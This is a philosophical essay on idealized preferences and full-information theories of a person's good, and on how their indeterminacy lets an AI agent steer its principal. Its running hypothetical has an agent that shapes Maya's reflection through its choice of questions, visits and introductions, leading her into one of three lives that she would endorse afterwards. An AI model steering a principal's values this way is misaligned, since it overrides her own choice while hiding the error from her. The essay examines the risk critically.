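# Indeterminacy of a person's idealized preferences and the room it leaves for AI steering

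## Idealized preferences and the agent that acts on them

In moral philosophy, an idealization is a procedure that turns a person's actual attitudes into those she would have under better conditions, such as full information and sound reasoning. The preferences it yields are her idealized preferences. Many philosophers have held that these, rather than her current preferences, determine what is good for her. Some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea, proposing that a powerful AI system should do what people would want on reflection, since what they ask for in the moment may be a mistake.

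Both uses assume that there is something definite that a person would want. Critics doubt this, arguing that one person may have several idealized selves, all well informed and reasoning soundly, who want different lives for her. If the critics are right, an AI agent that serves her idealized preferences must make a choice that its instructions do not settle, and it will often be able to influence what she thinks of the result.

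### Why actual wants mislead

The usual starting point is a case from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. His desire would explain his mixing the petrol with tonic and drinking it, but Williams found it very odd to say that he has a reason to do so. Williams concluded that a desire gives a person no reason to act when it depends on a false belief, or when the person is wrong that the act would satisfy it. Williams was writing about reasons for action and not about a person's good, but the case applies there too, since drinking petrol isn't good for the man, however much he wants what is in the bottle.

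People also fail to want things that would benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart but would be unhappy with him, and a man who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Such cases lead many philosophers to the full-information account, the view that a person's good is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what her possible lives would be like.

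Not everyone thinks it is necessary to idealize preferences. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. Heathwood argues that a theory that counts only actual desires can explain why eating the pie would leave him worse off on balance. Eating it is good for him in itself, because he wants it so much, but it will make him ill and frustrate many of his other desires. An advantage of this reply is that it doesn't require guessing what he would want after learning the facts. It seems less helpful in the pineapple case, where the theory has no present desire for the fruit to take into account.

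The philosopher David Enoch raises a deeper objection, which Sobel sets out and answers. It makes sense to check the batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. Enoch argued that, in the same way, correcting a person's desires makes sense only if they are supposed to track a good that exists independently of them, which full-information theorists deny. Sobel replies that information serves a different purpose, which is to make her desire a response to the option as it really would be rather than to a false picture of it. Someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream will cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting, without having to suppose that she has a correct favourite apart from what she likes. The reply is convincing for ice cream, but it is less clear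 that it works as well for a choice between lives, because nobody can try one life and then clear away its effects before trying another.

### From informed wants to informed advice

The simplest full-information account says that a thing is good for a person if she would want it for herself once informed. This account fails even in trivial cases. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, consider someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. Her fully informed self already knows the times, so she doesn't want to look them up. Taken literally, the account implies that looking them up would do her no good. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, saw that the problem is general, since a fully informed self already has all the information and so wants no more. Tastes raise a similar problem. Heathwood quotes James Griffin's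 remark that you would do him no favour by giving him caviar now, before he has trained his palate, even if a better-educated Griffin would want it.

Ideal advisor theories address this problem by asking what a purely hypothetical adviser, the fully informed, well-reasoning version of a person, would want for her actual self. Those wishes determine the person's good, and they take into account her actual ignorance and untrained palate. The informed filmgoer has no use for the session times, but she would want her actual self to look them up.

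Railton's version starts with an actual person, A, who becomes A+ when he is given unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, how quickly they would help, and that they would even ease his homesickness, so he would want Lonnie to want those instead.

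The idea took about a century to reach this form. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered identifying a man's future good with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him, though Heathwood notes that Sidgwick did not finally endorse the view. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the idea to whole lives, defining a person's good as the plan she would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts and on what it would be like to carry out each plan. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) describes in Brandt's words as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he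 would prefer the new post after such treatment. Railton (1986) defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his actual position "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and were "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". (Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to one's ends.) Murphy (1999) observes that, of Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton asks what a person would want herself to want. Rosati (1995) nevertheless groups all these views as "Ideal Advisor" theories. Criticism of Railton's account continues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025).

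Moving to advice creates another difficulty, because information alone does not make an advisor kind. Heathwood points out that Griffin's ideal self might feel only disdain for someone so uncultivated, and wish him ill. Stipulating that the advisor wants what is good for the person would be circular, since the theory was supposed to explain what is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the advisor also has to adjust his own desires to suit someone in a different position, and that Railton's formulation supplies no standard for doing so. Shemmer proposes some standards, for example that the advice must be reasonable and must be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person who receives it.

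Any fully developed theory of idealized preferences will set standards for information, reasoning, and perhaps justifiability. An idealization is admissible if it meets all of the theory's standards, so that the theory gives no reason to prefer another. This definition allows more than one admissible idealization.

### When there is no single answer

An advisor's answer can be hard to state for quite different reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

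Sometimes there is a fact about what a person's informed self would advise, but nobody knows it. The man with the cherry pie may not know whether he is allergic, and his informed self's advice depends on the answer. Better evidence, such as an allergy test, would resolve this kind of ignorance.

Idealized preferences are sometimes vague at the edges. Suppose that a woman's informed self wants her to stop working too much. Eighty hours a week is too much and thirty is not, but there is no exact cutoff between them for research to find. This vagueness rarely does much harm, because the advice is clear enough for anyone well away from the cutoff region.

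In other cases, several answers are equally good. Lonnie-Plus may not care whether Lonnie drinks water or weak tea, as long as he drinks. Rosati notes that whole lives may also tie for best. This possibility didn't trouble Railton, who thought a person's good would then be plural but just as real.

A tie of this sort has a single judge, who ranks the options equally. But two admissible idealizations of the same person might produce advisors who disagree, one firmly ranking a life of work first and the other a life of leisure. The person's idealized preference is indeterminate if there is no fact about which admissible idealization is right, as opposed to a fact we don't know. The two answers are equally good only in the sense that the theory favours neither advisor. A small bonus breaks a tie but doesn't settle this disagreement. Lonnie-Plus, who was indifferent, will choose the tea if a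 little honey is added, but the advisor who prefers leisure will still reject the life of work if the salary is slightly higher.

Railton took this possibility more seriously than he took ties. He wondered whether the description of A+ is definite enough to fix what A+ would want, and suggested that one might get from A to A+ through many small changes of belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire. This approach works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which Railton admitted was a big "if". The alternative is path dependence, in which the endpoint of reflection depends on the order in which information, arguments and experiences arrive.

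### Why an agent needs a theory of idealization

A philosopher can define a person's good by reference to a hypothetical advisor, but an AI agent needs some way to find out what that good is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). According to the summary in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a very powerful AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. It would act to the extent that most people, with these improvements, would want the same things.

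Yudkowsky's proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss a version for one individual. They contrast it with philosophers' ideal advisor theories, which are accounts of what a person's good is. The individual version is meant only as a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what that good is, so an imperfect procedure may be good enough. This is a fair reply to demands for precision, but it doesn't help if the admissible idealizations disagree and there is no fact for the procedure to be accurate about.

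Even a more modest agent, one that acts for a single person (its principal), has to idealize her preferences somewhat if it is to help her when her beliefs are wrong. Yudkowsky gave an example in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, replying to the suggestion that an agent could simply learn how she makes decisions and do what she would do. Suppose she is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model of her decisions will predict that she drinks the bleach. To hand her water instead, the agent must separate what she values from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own better ones, and run the model again. This procedure is already a thin idealization. Yudkowsky also conceded that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy, and that getting coherent advice out of it is not trivial.

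In the case of the glass of bleach, idealizing the principal's preference requires only correcting one false belief. For a choice of career, someone must also decide how vividly she has to imagine each option, how long she reflects, whose arguments she hears, and which of her habits of thought count as biases to be removed. Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* lists several of these as different types of idealization, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to yield the same preferences. An agent told to "do what she would want on reflection" can't carry out that instruction until either its designer or the agent itself has made these decisions.

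The agent will also need to learn about its principal, and the learning may change her. Railton observed that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one then reports. An agent that asks questions, suggests reading and arranges visits does much more than prompt reflection. Influenceable learning is the learning of a person's preferences in which the learner's actions can affect which preferences it learns. Steering is an agent's influence on its principal's reflection that makes one outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent can therefore steer just by asking about one thing before another.

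### Maya

Suppose Maya asks her agent to arrange her next ten years as she would want on reflection. She lets it write to people for her and plan her time, and she expects it to ask her questions and show her what her options are like.

The agent finds three idealizations that fit Maya. In one, she thinks hard about the scientific problems that have interested her since she was a student, and wants a research career in a distant city. In another, she imagines in detail seeing her parents and sister only at holidays, and wants part-time work near her family. In the third, she spends a long time among religious people, comes to share their faith, and wants to live in a religious community. All three informed Mayas know the same facts and make no mistakes in reasoning.

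Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a conversion that his information permits but does not require, and argues that it would be unreasonable for the unconverted person to follow suit. This argument could be used to rule out the religious life for Maya, but it seems to threaten the other two lives as well, because her information doesn't require her to put research or her family first either.

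Each informed Maya wants her own life for the actual Maya and would advise her against the other two, so no advisor ranks the three lives as tied. Learning more about the laboratory, her parents' health or the community's rules would not resolve their disagreement, because all three advisors already know those facts.

Picking one idealization and seeing whether Maya is glad of it afterwards would be a poor test, because all three are self-ratifying, meaning that she would endorse any of them after undergoing it. Sidgwick warned against relying on this sort of evidence. He observed that some conduct changes people's desires until they want their lesser good more than their greater, so a lack of regret does not prove that someone acted for his good. Sidgwick was thinking of people who had sunk into something worse. But by the theory's own standards, none of Maya's three lives is the lesser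 one, and she would be sincerely content in whichever she was led to. If all three idealizations are admissible, what stops the agent from picking one and bringing Maya round to it?

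## The view that facts about a person fix what she would want

One answer is that Maya's temperament, history and circumstances already determine what she would want if she were fully informed. If so, at most one of the agent's three predictions is right. An agent that led her into one of the other lives would be making a mistake about her, even if she took to it happily.

### The facts behind an informed want

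Railton began his defence of this view with ordinary wants, which he compared to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of what sugar is like, how her body responds to it and the conditions in which she eats it. Likewise, she wants something because of what it is like and how she is constituted. He called these underlying facts the reduction basis of the taste or the want. They are facts about a particular person, but he thought them as objective as facts about stones, since they don't depend on what anyone believes about them.

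An informed want also has a reduction basis. Lonnie-Plus's wish that the dehydrated Lonnie want clear fluids depends on Lonnie's present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, what further dehydration would do to him, and which drinks he can get. Railton held that these facts, rather than Lonnie-Plus's wish, make clear fluids good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to have them because they are good for him.

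He illustrated the point with radioactive decay. Suppose that someone with ideal knowledge of physics would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The uranium has this probability because of the laws of physics and the state of the sample, not because an ideal physicist would say so.

This helps with the worry that it is strange for Maya's good to depend on the opinions of an ideal advisor who doesn't exist. A glass's actual structure makes it true that the glass would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected papers, stresses that a person's actual dispositions make his claims about her informed self true in the same way.

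Railton also wanted a person's interests to explain what happens to her. Tad, a second traveller in Lonnie's condition, wants clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, but Tad did better because his wants matched his interests more closely. Lonnie's wants can improve through trial and error. After the milk makes him feel worse, he sees a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and feels much better the next morning. After more such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, though he may never learn why they help.

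Railton thought that people discover more than their bodily needs in this way. A student who expects to become a mathematician may take courses in mathematics and philosophy and come to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. But Railton called the process unreliable, especially where a choice affects a person's satisfaction only indirectly, and he thought someone could live a normal life without recognizing some of his most fundamental interests. Maya has less opportunity to learn from experience than Lonnie, because he can learn over several illnesses and she will live through the next decade only once.

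None of this shows that the facts about a person always yield one answer, and Railton didn't claim to know in advance how determinate they are. Besides suggesting that one might reach the informed self by small, predictable steps, he gave another reason for optimism. People who differ markedly in what they want from a career or a style of life tend to differ markedly in their beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. So a description that settles all of the informed self's beliefs may also settle most of his desires. A general theory of how desires vary with beliefs would even let us work out a person's interests from facts about him, without imagining an informed self. Railton admitted that this, too, depended on a big "if".

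The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the causation could run the other way, with people who want different careers learning different things as a result. Maya's case also challenges the claim, since her three informed selves agree about every fact and still want different lives. A defender of determinacy has to say that the description of the case leaves something out. Perhaps, given her temperament, the actual Maya would become only one of those women, and the agent has been wrong about the other two.

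### A drink and a music festival

Lonnie's case is easy for the view because he already wants to feel better, and the facts about his body determine which drink will help. Zhuang argues that the view has much more trouble with intrinsic interests, meaning things that are good for a person without serving any further interest of his. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is intrinsically good for David, his informed self would want him to go. But what makes it true that his informed self would want this?

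Zhuang considers three possibilities. The first is that only the informed David can tell what he would want, in which case the theory relies on an unexplained personal desire and seems circular. The second is that we can tell because David is already a fan of music. Then his good depends on his present state of mind, and the theory would not apply to someone who had never heard music but would love it. The third is that we can tell that David would become a fan once he was informed. But the actual David may feel nothing for music, and it is hard to see why the informed David's enthusiasm should give him a reason to go out.

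Railton has a fairly good reply to the second of these worries. Lonnie's reduction basis included his ability to acquire new tastes, and David's can too. A man who has never heard a note may still have the ear and temperament to love music, and this is a fact about him now. It can be a fact about his mind, because Railton required only that a person's good not depend on his opinion of it. The reply works less well when a person could acquire several tastes that exclude one another. David can go to the festival and still enjoy the radio tomorrow, but Maya may have the capacity for all three of her lives, and we couldn't tell from a list of her capacities which of them she would want to use.

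### Brandt's repeated exposure

Richard Brandt, whose work influenced Railton's, described a process that a person might actually begin. In "cognitive psychotherapy", as he called it in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), she repeatedly brings to mind the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at the times when it bears on that desire. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it.

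Brandt thought the process would work because people acquire many desires by association, and associations weaken when experience fails to support them. Suppose a boy's parents sneer at manual workers, and he grows up with a strong aversion to carpentry. As an adult, he repeatedly pictures what carpenters do, what they earn and how they feel about their work. If his aversion came only from his parents' sneering, it should fade. If he simply dislikes sawdust and noise, it will remain, and Brandt would accept that result.

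Brandt also required that the change come from the person's response to the information alone. Nobody may sway her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or by artificially inducing a mood. These restrictions rule out some of the cruder ways an agent might get Maya to adopt its own choice, but they don't rule out all influence, because somebody still has to decide which true facts she pictures and how often.

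Murphy points out that Brandt also required less information, only knowledge of "established facts", while Sidgwick and Railton asked for perfect or full information. Brandt's version therefore sounds more feasible. Its result could also be definite in a clear sense, because if the laws of psychology determine which desires will fade under which information, the outcome for a given person is a matter of fact, whether or not she ever goes through with the treatment.

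### Two attractions of the view

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives several examples of the changes in desire that make such theories appealing. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass when he learns that it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting this on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard becomes less keen when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, the information seems to have improved the person's desires.

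Loeb traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be connected in some way to what can move her. This is a form of internalism, the view that nothing can be good for someone if she could not care about it. The epistemological intuition is that people can better judge what is good for them when they know more. The theories seem to respect both intuitions, since the advisor knows everything relevant and is also, in some sense, the person herself.

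Loeb argues that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions. An advisor who knows more should have better judgement, but it is less obvious that her wishes will matter to the person she advises. Learning a fact about poison leaves the thirsty man much as he was, but complete knowledge of every life he could lead may turn him into someone whose concerns he doesn't now share.

### Separating ends from beliefs

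Commenting on the version of coherent extrapolated volition for one individual, Yudkowsky wanted a definition of what a person would want on reflection that a programmer could work from. He imagined a philosophy student who tells the author of a chess program to have it make "good moves", meaning wise, well-informed moves that nobody will later regret. The programmer can do nothing with this advice. He can start once he knows that a good move is one that leads, against the opponent's replies, to a position that a computable test counts as a win. No computer can search the whole game, but with this definition the programmer knows what his shortcuts should approximate.

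He used the same procedure as for the glass of bleach. The AI separates a person's ends from her beliefs, corrects the beliefs, and runs its model of her again. For harder questions, the AI can run the model for longer, give the model accurate knowledge of itself, and perhaps let it make some choices about how it will change.

One substantial assumption of this procedure is that people's ends and beliefs are separate enough for an observer to tell them apart. Suppose that Maya turns down every dinner invitation from a former colleague. She may not care for his company, or she may enjoy it but believe that he invites her out of pity. A model could predict her refusals perfectly with either explanation, but only the second would lead it to predict that she would accept if her beliefs were corrected. The agent could ask her which is true, but she may not be sure herself.

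Another assumption is that Maya's ends will survive when her beliefs change. This is difficult to apply to the religious life. If her possible faith is a belief about the world, the AI will replace it with its own belief about God, and there may then be no informed Maya who wants to join the community. If the faith is a way of valuing things, the AI should leave it alone. The AI's prediction for the next ten years therefore depends on whether it classifies her faith as a belief or a way of valuing, and people who have such faith might reasonably classify it either way.

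The procedure also works only if her ends are consistent with one another. Yudkowsky noted that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and that experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever option they choose, they prefer another. To get usable advice, an AI has to repair the person's preferences as well as correct her beliefs, and Yudkowsky doubted that more knowledge and longer reflection would be enough to repair them.

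The assumptions have some plausibility. A friend who knocks bleach out of the hand of someone about to drink it by mistake is distinguishing what she values from what she believes, and nobody objects to that. In most everyday cases, any sensible way of separating the two will produce the same advice. The view that a person's good is definite requires all sensible ways to agree even about how she should live for ten years, and everyday cases provide little evidence about whether they do.

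### Whether anyone could judge all her lives

Maya's informed self must compare a career in research, a life near her family and a life of faith. Several philosophers have doubted that any one person could make such a comparison. Sobel found the full-information approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), partly because a person's informed selves at different times might disagree and partly because of what the person would have to go through to become informed.

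The argument starts from the claim that a person can judge some lives only by living them. Maya can read about daily prayer in a religious community, but she may not learn from reading what it is like for a believer. If so, her advisor needs experience as well as facts, and must live each life open to Maya.

But living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. If the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, she will experience only the first as Maya would have. She will enter the religious community remembering thirty years of laboratory work, so she won't experience it as a lifelong believer does. A death that occurs in all three lives will surprise her only the first time.

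Sobel therefore considered an amnesia model as the most plausible way for the advisor to get the experience she needs. She lives each life without any memory of the others, then regains all the memories and gives her verdict. The amnesia keeps the other lives from affecting how she experiences each one, but she compares them afterwards, when she remembers everything at once and sees it from a point of view that belongs to none of the lives. She may then be unable to appreciate an experience she has had. For example, devotion she felt in one life may seem naive when she also remembers thirty years as a sceptical scientist.

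Sobel also thought that recovering the memories of so many lives at once might drive the advisor insane. A theorist can stipulate that she stays sane, but that may be impossible. Perhaps only someone very unlike Maya could stay sane through the process, and then it is hard to see why that person's preferences should determine what is good for Maya.

A related argument concerns the advisor's character. The examples in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) include choosing between a secular life and a religious one, and between developing one's intellect and developing one's empathy. A person who chooses either path will acquire its loves and hates and come to value some of what it contains. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, contrasts such choices with choosing an ice cream. Someone who eats liquorice ice cream will have the same tastes afterward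 as if she had eaten peach. But someone who chooses between sympathetic attention to others and resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle.

One normally has to be a certain kind of person to appreciate either of those lives fully. Rosati argues that an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so psychologically changeable that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer one of them. Sobel's advisor, by contrast, does have a point of view, but it distorts the lives she remembers. Shemmer regards the two arguments as much the same objection, that the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once, and thinks it succeeds against the usual form of the full-information account.

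In reply, Yudkowsky questioned whether the right judgement of a life is the one a person would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin now. Under his proposal, the AI predicts the experiences in each life and evaluates them by his present values, including the value he places on satisfying desires he doesn't have yet. Because nobody has to live through a series of lives, the proposal doesn't require amnesia.

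This is convincing about heroin, because we have independent reasons to distrust what addicts want. It is less convincing about faith. A believer could say that Maya's present values are what prevent her from seeing the worth of a religious life, and that judging it by those values prejudges the question. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had only shifted the difficulty, because the AI still has to give some weight to what a future self would care about without adopting that self's desires, and he had no procedure for this. He also did not know how a system without conscious experiences should form values about them.

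Another reply is that an informed self might only need to compare lives two at a time, repeating each comparison and calling a pair roughly equal when she couldn't decide. Someone who has tried two jobs for a year each can usually say which she preferred, even though she tried them in a particular order and remembers them imperfectly. Giving a life two points for each win and one for each rough tie would then produce a ranking. This method would work best if the informed self judged only how satisfying each life felt to live, since there might then be a fact for her repeated judgements to converge on. But how satisfying a life feels is a different question from whether the person would want it, since many people would refuse a very satisfying life if it depended on cruelty or on a lie.

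Muehlhauser and Williamson want only a reasonably accurate procedure for an AI. Their proposal avoids the amnesia by having several simulated selves vote, none of whom has to live through more than one life.

### Asking for less information

Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the advisor knows everything about the person's options, and not to an account on which a person's good is what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such an account, since she writes approvingly of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy also allows that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, although he defends a theory that doesn't rely on hypothetical desires.

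Loeb argues that if the limit is the science of a person's own day, her good depends implausibly on when she lives. A sailor with scurvy in 1500 would have benefited from citrus fruit whether or not anyone then knew it. Norlin's wording handles this case, because the sailor could have understood the facts about citrus if someone had told him. It doesn't help as much with Maya. She can find out what a life of faith is like, but perhaps only by becoming a believer, and she can find out what it is like never to have had faith, but not once she has become one. If both count as things she is capable of knowing, the advisor again needs incompatible points of view. If they don't, the advisor has to choose between lives she doesn't fully understand.

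Sobel's later reply to Enoch makes it harder to settle for an advisor with limited information. He credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire full-information accounts. Mill proposed that one thing contributes more to a person's well-being than another if, moral considerations aside, she prefers it when fully acquainted with both. If information matters for the reason Sobel gave Enoch, we have good reason to want a fully informed advisor, but this doesn't answer Sobel's earlier argument that no such advisor could fill that role.

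A defender of determinacy can also draw on Railton's point about the order of explanation. If facts about Maya make one life best for her, that life is best even if no advisor who could report this is possible. The impossibility would only limit what we can know, just as the centre of the sun has a temperature even though no thermometer could survive there. Norlin adds that Rosati never strictly proves such an advisor impossible, and shows only that trying to imagine one leads to serious difficulties.

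The thermometer reply is sound, but it leaves the defender with more to explain. Physicists can say what temperature is without mentioning thermometers, whereas the full-information account defined Maya's good by what her informed self would want. If no such self is possible, the defender needs another way to say which facts about Maya make a life good for her. Railton hoped that a theory of how desires vary with beliefs would do this. Until somebody has such a theory, nobody has shown that the facts favour one of Maya's lives.

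### Whether the advice would matter to her

Sobel's last objection is that even an advisor who could compare all the lives might give bad advice, because she might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Having known perfect understanding and the best lives available, she may see an ordinary life the way most of us see a life with severe brain damage. She would be judging that life by how far it falls below her own, rather than by whether it is worth living for the person who has it.

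Railton had noticed a milder form of this problem. He allowed that an informed self, when he considers his ordinary self, might be psychologically unable to set aside the desires that come with his own improved condition. Railton compared this to a measurement that disturbs the thing measured. He took it as a reason to be cautious in saying what a person's interests are and to develop a theory of such disturbances, but not to doubt that people have interests.

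Yudkowsky suggested how an AI might correct for the disturbance. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so an advisor who compares an ordinary life with her own will see an enormous loss. But such comparisons with one's own position can also produce circular preferences, so the AI already has to convert them into judgements of outcomes to get coherent advice. Without these comparisons, the advisor would no longer experience an ordinary life as a loss. With an accurate model of the actual person, she would also see that small improvements would bring that person real joy. One could add that an advisor who finds ordinary minds so limited might recommend improving them, if that were possible, before she recommended death.

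Yudkowsky's correction seems a good answer to the charge that the advisor's own good fortune would bias her. But it depends on treating her sense of loss as a distortion. Some people care how their life compares with what it was or might have been, and an AI that removes all such comparisons changes what they value.

Rosati's other argument applies to ordinary advice as well as the extreme kind. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that the wishes of a fully informed self may not. In Norlin's example, someone freely points out her friends' faults and has no idea how much discomfort she causes. Her advisor would need empathy to understand that discomfort. But if she has no empathy herself, the advisor's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her is obsessed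 with it. Shemmer gives a similar case, in which an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned to love proving theorems.

Railton's move to advice partly avoids the labourer's problem, since the mathematician may well not want the labourer to take up mathematics. It doesn't remove Rosati's worry, because a person told what her advisor wants could still reply that the advisor isn't really her. Rosati did not think this reply was always decisive. She thought we could accept an informed self's authority as long as that self's point of view addresses the concerns that led us to look for it.

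Railton relied on psychology here. Someone who wonders whether a desire is good for her usually suspects that she knows too little or hasn't thought clearly. If she became vividly convinced that her informed self would not want her to have the desire, she would presumably count that against acting on it. He conceded that logic and reason might not require this response. Norlin also considers it an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted.

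Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati more directly. Rosati had objected that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motives, and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If a tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the empathetic advisor can appeal to that wish. But this reply does not help with someone who is tactless and content to be so.

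Beaulieu also maintains that becoming fully informed changes a person for the better, so a difference between her motives and her advisor's gives her no reason to reject the advice. This argument needs a standard of benefit that doesn't come from the advisor. If the changes count as beneficial only because the informed self is glad of them, the argument assumes the advisor's authority, which it is meant to establish. A convert to any of Maya's three lives could also call the change beneficial because she is glad of it.

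Sarch (2010) argues that we should reject the view that something can enhance a person's well-being in itself only if she is capable of caring about it, and finds fault with all five of Rosati's arguments for it. If he is right, the tactless woman's indifference doesn't show that her advisor is mistaken. But a full-information theorist should hesitate to rely on his argument, because the connection with what a person can care about was one of the two things that Loeb thought made the theory attractive. Anyone who gives up that connection has less reason to consult a person's informed desires at all.

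### An error that nobody notices

Suppose the view is right, and the facts about Maya favour part-time work near her family. Her agent predicts that she would choose research. It arranges visits to the laboratory, introduces her to people she admires, and helps her move to the distant city, where she does well and says on reflection that she wouldn't have chosen otherwise. The agent's prediction was still false. It made the same kind of mistake as someone who thinks milk would have been good for Lonnie, but its mistake is much harder to detect, because Lonnie at least felt worse.

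Maya's contentment is some evidence that the agent's prediction was right, since Railton expected people whose wants match their interests to find their lives more satisfactory. But he also thought that someone could be wrongly convinced that her wants reflected her interests, so Maya's approval cannot make the prediction true.

Ten years in the city will change Maya, and by the end of them research may really be the best life for her. Railton accepted that a person's past choices help shape her interests, just as they affect her weight and income. But he tied what is good for someone at a given time to the facts at that time. When Maya asked what she should do, living near her family was still better for her, so by that standard the agent's answer was wrong, even if neither of them ever finds out.

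## The view that many idealizations fit the same person equally well

The facts about Maya might instead favour none of her three lives over the others. Philosophers have given several arguments that people can be in this position, but some show only that a theory has left open a question its author could answer by adding a rule. To establish indeterminacy, an argument must also show that any such rule would be arbitrary.

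### An informed self for every age

Under the theory, Maya should follow her informed self, but her outlook will change as she gets older, and she has an informed self for every moment of her life. Informed versions of her at thirty and at fifty would know the same facts, but they would start from different concerns and might give her different advice about the same decade. This is Sobel's "too many voices" objection, which Muehlhauser and Williamson restate.

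The simplest response is to pick a moment. The present seems less arbitrary than any other, though Muehlhauser and Williamson think any choice would be ad hoc. Railton tied a person's good at a given time to the facts at that time, so if Maya asks her question at thirty, he can say that the informed version of her at thirty should answer it. The drawback is that the decision will shape years in which Maya cares about other things, and her later self gets no say in it.

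Another response is to combine the advice of all the informed selves. Suppose the informed thirty-year-old gives research 8 points and life near her family 5, while the informed fifty-year-old gives them 4 and 6. Research wins 12 to 11. But a point may not mean the same thing to both selves. If the older one feels more strongly about everything and we double her points to reflect that, family life wins 17 to 16. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to the problem of measuring one person's well-being against another's. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who defends a nineteenth-century view, held by Sidgwick among others, that the problem is just as serious within a single life.

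A defender could also deny that the informed selves would disagree. Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that this is a substantial claim that needs an argument. Full information would certainly remove some disagreements, for example if the younger Maya underestimates how much she will miss her parents. It is less clear that full information would remove a difference in how much each woman minds missing them.

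The objection shows that a person's informed selves at different times may conflict, but not that Maya has more than one informed self at thirty. Someone who lets the present self decide can therefore accept the objection and still believe that Maya's question has one answer. Sobel didn't think his objections discredited subjectivism in general, the family of views on which a person's good or her reasons depend on her own attitudes. In 2017 he published *From Valuing to Value: A Defense of Subjectivism*.

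### One set of facts, many pictures

Brandt asked a person to represent the relevant facts to herself vividly and repeatedly. Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which may have different effects on what she wants. Suppose Maya would see her family on twenty-five days a year if she moved to the distant city. She can think of this as twenty-five days together or as 340 days apart. She can picture her parents opening the door to her at Christmas or eating dinner without her in March. All of these representations are accurate, and she could repeat any of them as often as Brandt required, but they probably won't leave her equally keen to move.

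Brandt can't easily say which of these pictures she should use. He described the whole process as "value-free reflection", so he can't tell her to choose the one that best conveys how much her family matters.

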